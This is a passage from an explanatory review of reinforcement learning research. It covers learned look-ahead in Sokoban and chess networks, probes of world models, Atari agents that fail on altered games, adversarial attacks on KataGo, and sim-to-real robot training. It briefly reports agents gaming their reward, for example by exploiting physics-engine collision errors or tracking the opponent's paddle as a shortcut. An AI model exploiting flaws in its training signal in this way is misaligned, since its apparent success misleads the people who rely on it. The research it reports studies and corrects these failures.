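| Box-movement channels alone | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels alone | 53.2% |
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
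| Directions found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Directions found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The 99.7 per cent is the least informative figure here because those channels hold little more than the output. Agent-movement channels score lower than box-movement channels partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. The probe for agent movement did much worse than the channels because it also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The wall colours could cause the same mistake in the robot.

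Once the plan had been located, Taufeeque and colleagues could examine how the weights produce it. For example, a box's target might lie three squares to the right and two down, with open floor between them.

The network starts by marking short pieces of path. Some of its weights respond to the box and switch on the movement channels around it, while others respond to the target and switch on the squares from which a push could move a box onto the target.

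The network then extends these pieces. A set of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call a plan extension kernel takes an activation in the "box right" channel and copies it one square further right, where the box would be after the push. Another kernel works backwards from the target, one square to the left at a time. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can go right and then down. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight. When a path growing from the box meets one growing from the target, the network has a complete route.

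Walls and targets stop the growth by adding negative activation to the path channels. If a chain runs into a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activation back along the chain and erase its last few steps, so another branch can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the activation at a wall positive in one level. The network no longer backtracked and produced a route straight through the wall.

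In the example, the box could go right and then down, or down and then right. Each direction's channel suppresses the others on the same square, so a small initial advantage grows until only one route remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The network then copies the box's route into the channels for the player's own movements, selects the move at the player's current square and makes it.

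Sometimes two boxes must cross the same square at different times, for example one going right and another later going down. The network stores the later push in separate long-term channels and moves it into a short-term channel once the first push is over.

The extension kernels contain part of a transition function, namely that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. The network learned this from reward and uses it to choose its moves. So in this small environment, a model-free agent predicts the consequences of its actions and acts on those predictions. The agent used the Sokoban program only for practice, as DQN used the Atari emulator.

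The designers did make this knowledge easier to learn. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square, so it only has to learn the effect of a push once. Its channels also have the same layout as the board. A robot with a camera gets no such help, because a step forward changes the whole picture.

Taufeeque and colleagues used their findings to improve the network. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger boards its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. They multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 and read out the moves with a small probe, because the original output layer fits only one board size. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level that it had failed before. With a factor of 1.4, its plan for a 40 by 40 board got stuck in a loop.

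The algorithm also has a flaw that wouldn't show up in scores on ordinary levels. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every move, so it should prefer short routes, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect first. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two incomplete routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares away from completion, it chose the longer one.

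Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, contained the same kinds of channels and kernels. Some of the agent's behaviour remains unexplained, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because the best move may depend on an opponent's replies. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally searches as AlphaZero does, but its policy network also plays well on its own, choosing a move in a single pass without searching.

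Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether that single pass involves looking ahead. The network has 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In a typical puzzle, white gives up a knight, black's pawn takes it, and white's rook delivers checkmate. The network has to choose the first of these moves, and the rook move is the third.

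Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position in which the winning move worked less well. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land had a far larger effect than almost any other. Patching that square in one of these layers lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential of the 61 ordinary squares would reduce it only to about 37 per cent.

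They also found an attention head, a component that carries information between squares, that often links the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Removing this link, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, when the third move was a rook move, blocking the information that the rook heads carried from the rook's landing square usually did serious damage, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

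A probe correctly predicted the third move in 92 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights. As with Sokoban, the probe result would prove little without the interventions.

Jenner and colleagues studied one line of play per puzzle, so their experiments don't show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe recovered the seventh only slightly better than from a random network. The results varied a lot with the kind of position. For example, the head that matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved matters less in other puzzles.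 The algorithm in the Sokoban network is more like one general search procedure, because it works the same way all over the board.

### Correct answers that the network discards

A network can find the right move in a middle layer and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each of Leela's middle layers straight to its output stage, to see which move it would make if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some middle layer ranked the correct move first but the full network chose another. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

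Leela still used look-ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. Leela's own value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers generally favour a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent, and Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this preference overrides the solution. When they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles.

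This shows that the preference can suppress a correct answer, but not that every recovered answer was already present in an earlier layer. On a separate set of puzzles, the same shift also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover existing solutions. With the shift, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The last layers also help far more than they hurt in ordinary play. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network rated about 600 points above the one that stopped a layer earlier.

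This seriously complicates judging an agent by its choices. Someone who tested Leela on these puzzles would conclude from its moves that it can't find the winning line.

### What Leela learned from

Leela's look-ahead is poor evidence that an agent can learn how its environment works without being given the rules. According to Jenner and colleagues, the version they studied learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier Leela. Those searches compute each position from the true rules of chess, as AlphaZero's do. The network therefore trained on moves that a search had found best after working out the consequences of many alternatives, and it learned to reach similar conclusions in one pass.

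The network also has some knowledge of chess built in. For each square, the input lists the squares that some kind of piece could reach from it in one move, and the output stage excludes illegal moves. The list doesn't distinguish knights from bishops or rooks, so the network had to learn that distinction.

No simulator runs while the policy network chooses its move, so any look-ahead must be in its weights. But the true rules helped produce its training data, and they still affect its play. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles the network gets wrong. On average, the search spent 93 per cent of its effort on the correct move, so training would have taught the network the right answer if such positions had come up.

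The objection that people supplied the understanding therefore applies much more to Leela than to the DRC, which received only the board and its reward. But the DRC learned the effect of a few pushes on a small grid, which is far simpler than chess.

### When the agent can't see

The DRC and Leela see the whole board at every move, so they don't need to remember where things are, but a blind agent does. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues reported the maps in model-free agents that Li and colleagues mention. A blind robot's current input doesn't show the layout of the floor, so any map in its memory must come from its earlier movements. Such a map would be stronger evidence of learning than a map in a robot that sees the whole floor from above. But it would still represent how things are rather than predict what an action will do.

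*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Ha and Metz, 2019) uses a method called observational dropout, in which the agent sees the real environment at only some steps. At the others, it receives the output of its own internal model. Training never compares that output with what the agent would have seen. The model improves only because the agent earns more reward when the output is useful. In the experiments, the model came to work as a predictor.

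If the four-room robot's camera worked only one step in ten, a network would have to account for the robot's moves and the walls to fill in the missing pictures well. Freeman and colleagues' result shows that reward alone can produce prediction when the task requires it. But they provided a separate component for the missing observations, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary policy network would develop one. The component also has to be right only about what helps the agent act, as with a value-equivalent model.

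### Probing learned simulators

Some agents learn a simulator explicitly, and researchers can probe that too. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two such simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang used the probes to predict the positions of the ball and paddles, and the score in Breakout, and rated them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

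In Breakout, the simplest probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. They did so from the raw pixels too, so by Li and colleagues' standard neither simulator had learned these representations. The ball is a better test, because a probe on the raw pixels failed completely to find its horizontal position, while probes on IRIS and DIAMOND scored 0.85 and 0.81. Both scored just under 0.6 for the ball's height. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, probes on both simulators scored at least 0.95 for the ball.

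Most of this came from compressing each image. The part of IRIS that turns each image into a short code already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the part that predicts what comes next added only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the predicting part handles changes over time, which a probe of single frames can't measure.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. The further he pushed, the more its predictions changed. But he measured only the size of the change, and a big enough push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions. The evidence would be more convincing if he had shown that a push towards "ball further left" made IRIS predict a ball further left.

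A world model can locate the ball in Pong without accurately predicting how it will move. DIAMOND scored 0.98 for the ball's position, but the policy that Lu, Xia and colleagues trained inside a frozen DIAMOND model lost badly in the real game.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider directly measured how accurately learned models predict. They gave each model a recorded series of actions without the resulting observations, then compared the internal state it predicted with the one it formed when it also received the observations. Perfect agreement scores 100 per cent. They tested DreamerV3 and two other systems on three simple tasks with simulated bodies.

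When DreamerV3 learned to balance a pole on a cart from images, its predictions scored 64 per cent after ten steps, compared with 95 per cent when it learned from exact positions and speeds. TD-MPC2, which also learns its model partly from reward, scored 30 per cent from images. Across the three tasks, both systems could earn high rewards with poor predictions. The predictions were poor partly because a single image doesn't show speed. Giving TD-MPC2 the true speeds raised its score to 81 per cent but hardly changed its reward.

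The third system, LeWM, had the opposite problem. It learns only to predict, and plans with its model afterwards. When given images, its predictions scored 97 per cent after ten steps, but it earned only a fifth of the reward it earned when given exact positions and speeds. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than the period over which LeWM's predictions were tested. So good short-range predictions are neither necessary nor sufficient for high reward.

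### How far the findings carry

The Sokoban and chess studies show that training can produce a network that looks ahead, which some researchers had doubted, but they don't show how often it does. The researchers also chose cases where they had reason to expect look-ahead. The DRC already behaved like a planner, and Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

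These networks are small by present standards, and the simplest, the DRC, is the best understood. Nobody has worked out the algorithm of Leela's policy network, which has 109 million weights, in the detail that Taufeeque and colleagues achieved for the DRC. Chess and Sokoban are deterministic, and the player can see the whole board. Both networks also keep a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers know where to look. They would have no such guide with an agent that sees a cluttered room through a camera. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, but they regard it as an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

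A probe can miss a model that exists, because it detects only the facts that researchers test for, and only if the network encodes them in a simple enough form. Finding a model also doesn't prove that the network always relies on it. Li and colleagues mention a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It represents the board internally, but later studies found that it also depends on brittle rules of thumb. Such a network may do equally well with either method in the positions it trained on, and only unfamiliar positions would show which one it was using.

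## What happens when the environment is changed after training

Researchers can test whether a trained agent relies on brittle rules of thumb by stopping its learning, changing its environment and comparing its scores before and after the change. For example, a red lamp might stand by a robot's dock. If researchers move the lamp, a robot that steers by it will drive to the wrong place, but one that has learned the layout of the floor will still reach the dock.

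Making the task easier after training is a better test of what an agent learned than making it harder, because an agent that understood the original environment might still fail in a harder one. The old way of playing still works in an easier version, so the agent has nothing new to learn. If its score falls anyway, its policy probably depended on something that the change removed. A steady score is weaker evidence, because the change may not have affected what the policy depends on. For example, a robot that follows a lamp would do just as well if someone opened an extra doorway.

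### Following the wrong paddle

The clearest case comes from Pong. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) that trained agents use this shortcut, positioning their own paddle by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

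The researchers then made the opponent's paddle stand still. The ball still followed the same rules, and the game was easier because a paddle that doesn't move returns fewer balls. The agents played worse, even though a player who watched the ball would win more easily.

The agents had learned that the opponent's paddle and the ball move together in ordinary Pong, but not which of the two matters. An agent loses a point when the ball gets past it, wherever the opponent's paddle is. But as long as the paddle and the ball move together, a policy that tracks either one earns about the same reward, so more training in the same game does little to make the agent switch. Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models concerns this kind of gap in what an agent has learned.

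The test shows only what the policy relies on, so a Pong agent that fails might still represent the ball without using it. Leela similarly overrides some of its own solutions.

### Easier games, lower scores

Delfosse and colleagues used HackAtari, a set of about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, including Pong. In Kangaroo, for example, one change removes the monkeys that attack the player. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames each, or about 39 days of continuous play. For comparison, 128 people played 15 of the games.

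The agents' scores fell sharply on the easier versions of the games, with some exceptions, while people generally coped. IMPALA, a model-free method, still scored above human level on average in the altered games, but an agent that starts far enough above that level can lose much of its score and remain above it. Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen lost the least.

The comparison with people shows a real difference in behaviour, but it does not show that people learn more from the same experience. People come to Pong already knowing that balls bounce and that the point is to hit them, while the agents have to learn everything from the screen and the score.

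Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) later found the same weakness in Atari games rebuilt from scratch. In *JAXtari*, they rewrote more than 45 games as easily edited programs that run on graphics processors. They trained agents on 15 of them with PPO, a widely used model-free method, and tested the agents on altered versions. Their scores fell in most cases, even when the change only simplified the game or replaced the pictures of objects. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt games as in the originals, which suggests that these shortcuts come from the design of the games and not from quirks of the old emulator.

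The JAXtari paper also warns that some altered games are unfair tests because the changes affect the goal or the best policy. One of its changes turns bonuses into penalties. An agent that keeps collecting them is still following what it correctly learned in the original game, because it has not been told that the goal changed.

### How much depends on the input

How much performance drops depends greatly on the kind of change and on how the game is presented to the agent. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents, all trained with PPO on 40 million frames per game. One received the screen image. The other four received a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Two of these four received positions on the screen, and two received positions relative to an important object, usually the player's own character. In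 each pair, one agent used a simple network and the other a transformer, a type of network that can process a list in any order.

They measured the share of its performance that an agent kept:

ϱ = (score in the altered game − lowest possible score) / (score in the original − lowest possible score)

In Pong, where the lowest score is −21, an agent that falls from 21 to 0 keeps half of its performance.

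| What the agent received | Network | Loss when the whole scene shifted | Loss in HackAtari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | Convolutional | 88% | 7% |
| Objects, positions on the screen | Simple | 44% | 62% |
| Objects, positions on the screen | Transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Objects, relative positions | Simple | 5% | 7% |
| Objects, relative positions | Transformer | 1% | 4% |

The shift moved everything on the screen by the same small amount, without cutting anything off. The game was otherwise unchanged, yet the agent that played from images lost most of its performance. Another test changed the order of the objects in the list. The transformers lost almost nothing, but the agents with the simple network lost between 85 and 93 per cent of their performance, so they must have learned how to respond to "the third item" rather than to the ball or the enemy.

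These results complicate the finding that agents with object descriptions are the most robust, because two of the four agents with such descriptions did much worse in the HackAtari games than the agent with the screen image. Robustness seems to depend on how the description encodes positions rather than on whether the agent gets one.

The 7 per cent loss for the image-based agent is also surprisingly small compared with the earlier findings. The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it may hide some failures. An agent could fail completely in two out of ten games with little effect on the average. The choice of altered games also affects the result.

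The agents with relative positions withstood the shift because people chose to give them that input. If everything moves by the same amount, the relative positions stay the same, so the network receives exactly the same input as before. The agent never had to learn that only relative positions matter. In the HackAtari games, the game itself changes, so the small losses there are better evidence about what the agents learned. Relative positions may have made the right rule easier to learn than a shortcut.

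Derstroff and colleagues also tested how the choice of reference object affects performance. In a game of tag with moving distractors, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times in 500 steps when positions were relative to the player, and 0.7 times when they were relative to a distractor. A fixed landmark protects against shifts as well as the player does, but the agent that used one made only 1.4 catches. With the player as reference, an agent trained with five distractors did equally well with none or ten.

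None of the agents in these three studies had a learned world model, so the results don't show whether one would have helped. A good model of Pong would predict the ball's path from its position and direction, and an agent that planned with it could ignore the opponent's paddle. But a model can learn the same shortcut as a policy. In ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a model could predict the ball partly from the paddle, and nothing in its training data would show that this is unreliable. The models that Lu, Xia and colleagues examined lost track of the ball in unaltered Pong as soon as an unfamiliar player took over, so a learned model might not have helped these agents.

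### Beating a superhuman Go program

The Atari agents had to learn everything from experience, so their failures might be due to the lack of a correct model. Like AlphaZero, the Go program KataGo learned by self-play and searches with the exact rules, so it does have a correct model. It is far stronger than any human player in normal games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues changed the opponent but kept the rules the same. This is a change of environment for a program that learns by self-play, because it only played against itself in training.

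The adversary was a second program trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned like AlphaZero, except that it played every game against KataGo, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with about a thousandth of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

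A new adversary, trained against this patched version, found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

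The adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo playing without search. Search is measured in visits, which correspond to AlphaZero's simulations. Against the unpatched program, the adversary won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

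Human amateurs easily beat the adversary. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, but a Go expert on the team learned to exploit the same weakness without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

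Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. Human players who adapted the adversary's strategy have beaten both programs and two others.

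### Exact rules and wrong values

KataGo's search computes each new position from the rules of Go, including every capture, so it is never wrong about what a single move does to the board. The mistake is in its learned estimate of who is winning.

If the ring is captured beyond the point where the search stops, every line of play ends in a position that the network wrongly evaluates as won. The search then has little basis for preferring the moves that would save the ring. The network's move probabilities may also steer the search away from moves that would expose the error. More search helps because it reaches the capture earlier, but even ten million visits per move did not fix the problem.

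KataGo has to learn its estimates because calculating them from the rules would take any computer too long, and the estimates can be wrong even when the rules are correct.

KataGo had perfect dynamics and a great deal of search, but it still lost to a weak player when its learned judgement failed. Its wins must therefore depend heavily on that judgement, which counts against the objection that famous RL systems owe their success to the dynamics that people supplied. The result also counts against the claim that such systems understand their world, because KataGo had not learned from years' worth of games to recognise a surrounded ring, which a beginner can learn from a short explanation.

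The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not adapt, so some weakness was bound to turn up. The test could be considered unfair for that reason, since few human players would do well against an opponent who had studied them that way. But this doesn't explain why amateurs don't share the weakness, or why KataGo kept losing to it. A person who lost this way would be careful about rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network doesn't change between games.

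Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed only in the one stone that completed the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests that part of the error arises in those channels, but it doesn't show what they compute.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

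KataGo may fail because its training did not include positions with rings. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might find large rings hard to judge because it combines information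 from small neighbouring areas. The transformer reached professional strength.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
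| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95 per cent of games. The next adversary found a ring with a different size, place or interior. People barely notice these differences and can defend against all the variants in the same way. KataGo seems to have learned about the particular rings it saw in training rather than rings in general.

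The "gift" attack exploits superko, a rule that KataGo had been given explicitly. Superko forbids a move that would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo gives away two of them and then needs to capture one back, which superko forbids. KataGo's search applies this rule, and the network's input marks the moves that it rules out, but the network still failed to predict the rule's consequences a few moves ahead.

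The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional network is not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that always plays against a copy of itself sees only the positions the two create, and if neither attacks rings, neither learns to defend them. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, or finding new attacks with less computation, since the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences.

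### Training in many environments

In each of these failures, the agent trained in a single environment where its mistake never reduced its reward. The opponent in Pong always followed the ball, and KataGo's opponent never attacked a ring. A defender of RL can argue that the fault is in the training environments, not the method. If the opponent's paddle had stood still in half of the practice games, the agent would have lost points by tracking it and earned more reward by tracking the ball. JAXtari makes it easy to vary the rules and pictures during training, and roboticists already train with randomised physics.

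The repairs to KataGo support this reply only in part. More varied training protected it from the attacks it had practised against, but not from new variants. But the nine rounds of training used closely related adversaries, so they did not add much variety.

DeepMind's AdA, an agent from 2023, trained on a huge number of generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, where objects turn into other objects when they touch. The rules for this differ from task to task, and the agent can't always see them. No fixed routine works in every task, so the agent has to try things, remember what happened and use it in later attempts. On tasks it had never seen, the trained agent improved over a handful of attempts, about as quickly as human players did. Its network's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the improvement came from its memory of earlier attempts.

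Kinetix (2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to bring one shape into contact with another. The agent could then solve some hand-designed puzzles it had not trained on. After a little further training on a hand-designed puzzle, it did much better than an agent trained from scratch, and it solved some puzzles on which training from scratch failed completely.

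So reinforcement learning can produce agents that cope with unfamiliar environments, and AdA is the stronger example because it had to discover rules it had not been told. But in both projects, the new tasks ran in the same simulator as the training tasks and used the same kinds of parts. Unlike AlphaZero, these agents were not given the rules of each task to plan with, but they still depended on people to write the program that decides what varies between tasks and what stays the same. If such a program generated a million versions of Pong and the opponent followed the ball in all of them, an agent could still learn to track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

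## Robots and other machines trained in simulation

No simulator matches the physical world exactly, so a robot trained in one usually performs worse when it first runs in the real world. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap. They train in simulation anyway because practice on a real machine is slow and risky.

### Why robots practise in software

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking policy for the A1, a four-legged robot, on 1.2 billion simulated time steps. The policy picks 100 actions a second, so a real A1 would have to walk nonstop for about 139 days to collect the same experience. The simulation took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor. The simulator in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), built for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, was even faster, running about a thousand times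 faster than real time.

A robot that can't walk yet also falls a lot. Kumar and colleagues thought that even three to five minutes of real walking data might be impractical to collect on rocky ground, because the falls would damage the robot. A simulated fall does no damage, and the program can start the next attempt at once. A physical robot has to be picked up and can't be put back in exactly the same state, so the resets that help so much in theory are mostly unavailable. Zhu lists this among the reasons agents find it harder to explore and improve in real environments.

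### How large the gap can be

Kumar and colleagues name three causes of the gap between simulation and reality: the real robot differs from its simulated copy, real ground differs from simulated ground, and physics engines model contact forces and soft surfaces poorly. Small errors in individual steps also add up over a long task, as the simulation lemma describes.

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) measured how much performance can drop between simulation and reality. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation. In one test, the hand had to turn a block to up to 50 target orientations in a row without dropping it. One policy reached an average of 42.5 targets in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. A vision network trained on unvaried computer-generated images also did much worse in reality, where it misjudged the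 cube's orientation by 129 degrees, compared with 4 degrees in simulation.

Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality if the agent learns to exploit mistakes in the physics engine. *IndustReal* (2023), a project on robots that assemble parts, describes a common mistake in which simulated solid objects sometimes sink into each other. An agent can earn reward by exploiting the resulting wrong collision forces, but what it learns is then unlikely to work with real parts. The team measured how deeply the parts overlapped in each practice run, ignored runs with more than a millimetre of overlap, and weighted the reward in the others by the depth. Policies trained this way avoided overlap and were better at inserting a peg than policies trained without the correction.

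Training in a simulator can make a robot perform worse in the real world. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WEVO*, started with a policy that succeeded in 23 per cent of attempts on a real humanoid robot, averaged over three tasks. After further RL in a hand-built simulator, it succeeded in 10 per cent. They think the success rate fell because RL exploited differences between the simulator's images and the real camera's, but they didn't test this separately.

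### Measuring the machine

One way to correct a simulator is to measure the real machine. The team working on the ANYmal robot recorded how its joints responded to commands and trained a neural network to predict the response. They added this network to the simulator, alongside ordinary equations for rigid-body motion. Using policies trained in the corrected simulator, the real robot ran 25 per cent faster than its previous record and could get up after a fall.

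Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one and compared the joint positions. The lower part of the real hand's finger bends before the tip, as in a human hand, but both joints of the simulated finger moved by about the same amount. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger and adjusted them until the movements matched closely, which improved performance considerably.

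Every new machine needs new measurements, and some objects are too complicated to measure well. A Rubik's cube, for example, has 26 visible pieces that rub, jam and spring back into place. Akkaya and colleagues calibrated their simulated cube only roughly and relied on varying the simulation during training to make up for the inaccuracies.

### Varying what nobody can measure

In domain randomisation, the simulator changes properties such as friction, weight and motor strength from one practice run to the next. If the ranges are wide enough, the real machine's values probably lie inside them, and the engineers don't need to know where.

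Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges for the simulated properties. Training starts in a single simulation with measured values. The program then picks a property and tests the policy with that property at the edge of its current range. The range grows if the policy does well and shrinks if it does badly. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth), and the cube's width between 4.9 and 6.6 centimetres.

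| How the simulator varied in training | Average targets reached in simulation | Average targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the top two rows did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times as well as the other on the real hand. Each real average comes from only ten trials, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the simulated scores were clearly a poor guide to real performance.

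The manually chosen ranges in the top row were meant for an earlier version of the hand. A policy from that project had reached 18.8 targets, but it reached only 4.0 when the team reran it on the modified hardware. Its earlier success had depended partly on months of manual tuning.

Randomisation may make a policy too cautious, because the policy must work for every machine. Suppose the four-room robot can reach its dock over 14 cells of carpet, where it never slips, or over 10 cells of polished floor. On the polished floor, a step succeeds nine times in ten with new wheels and half the time with worn ones, so the route takes about 11 steps on average with new wheels and 20 with worn ones. If both kinds of wheel are equally likely and the robot can't tell which it has, it should always take the carpet, because the polished floor takes 15.6 steps on average. A robot with a memory could try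 a few steps on the polished floor, count the slips and then decide.

### Working out the ground from the last half second

Kumar and colleagues built such a memory into the A1 with a method they call rapid motor adaptation. In the first phase of training, a small network compresses 17 facts about the robot's simulated situation, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers. The policy uses these numbers together with the state of the robot's body.

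The real robot has no access to those facts, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. While the module is learning, the simulated robot walks with the module's estimates, so the training data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.

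In simulated tests on conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, the robot succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time with the adaptation module and 76.2 per cent when it received the true values. A single policy trained for all conditions, with no estimate of them, succeeded 62.4 per cent of the time, and a version that estimated the 17 facts themselves succeeded 56.5 per cent of the time. The same way of walking can suit different combinations of facts, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish them. Like a value-equivalent model, the eight numbers can leave out details that don't affect the task.

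The real A1 never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It got down a flight of steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials and crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic on its feet, in 90 per cent. In one crossing that Kumar and colleagues recorded in detail, two of the eight numbers changed when the feet began to slip. The knee motors then worked harder and the robot recovered its walking rhythm, but the two numbers stayed at their new values while the surface was still slippery.

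That recording is good evidence that the module registers a slippery surface, though it covers a single run. The robot also did much worse indoors with the module switched off, so it uses the estimates. But Kumar and colleagues designed this module and trained it on the correct answers, so unlike the Sokoban network, it doesn't show that reward alone can lead an agent to learn such things.

### What the robot hand remembered

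OpenAI's robot hand is better evidence on that point. Its policy had a general-purpose memory and never received the cube's size or mass during training. Akkaya and colleagues fitted a probe to the memory during simulated runs to predict whether a property was above or below its average. At the start of a run, the probe's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, accuracy was more than 80 per cent for size but only 50 to 60 per cent for mass.

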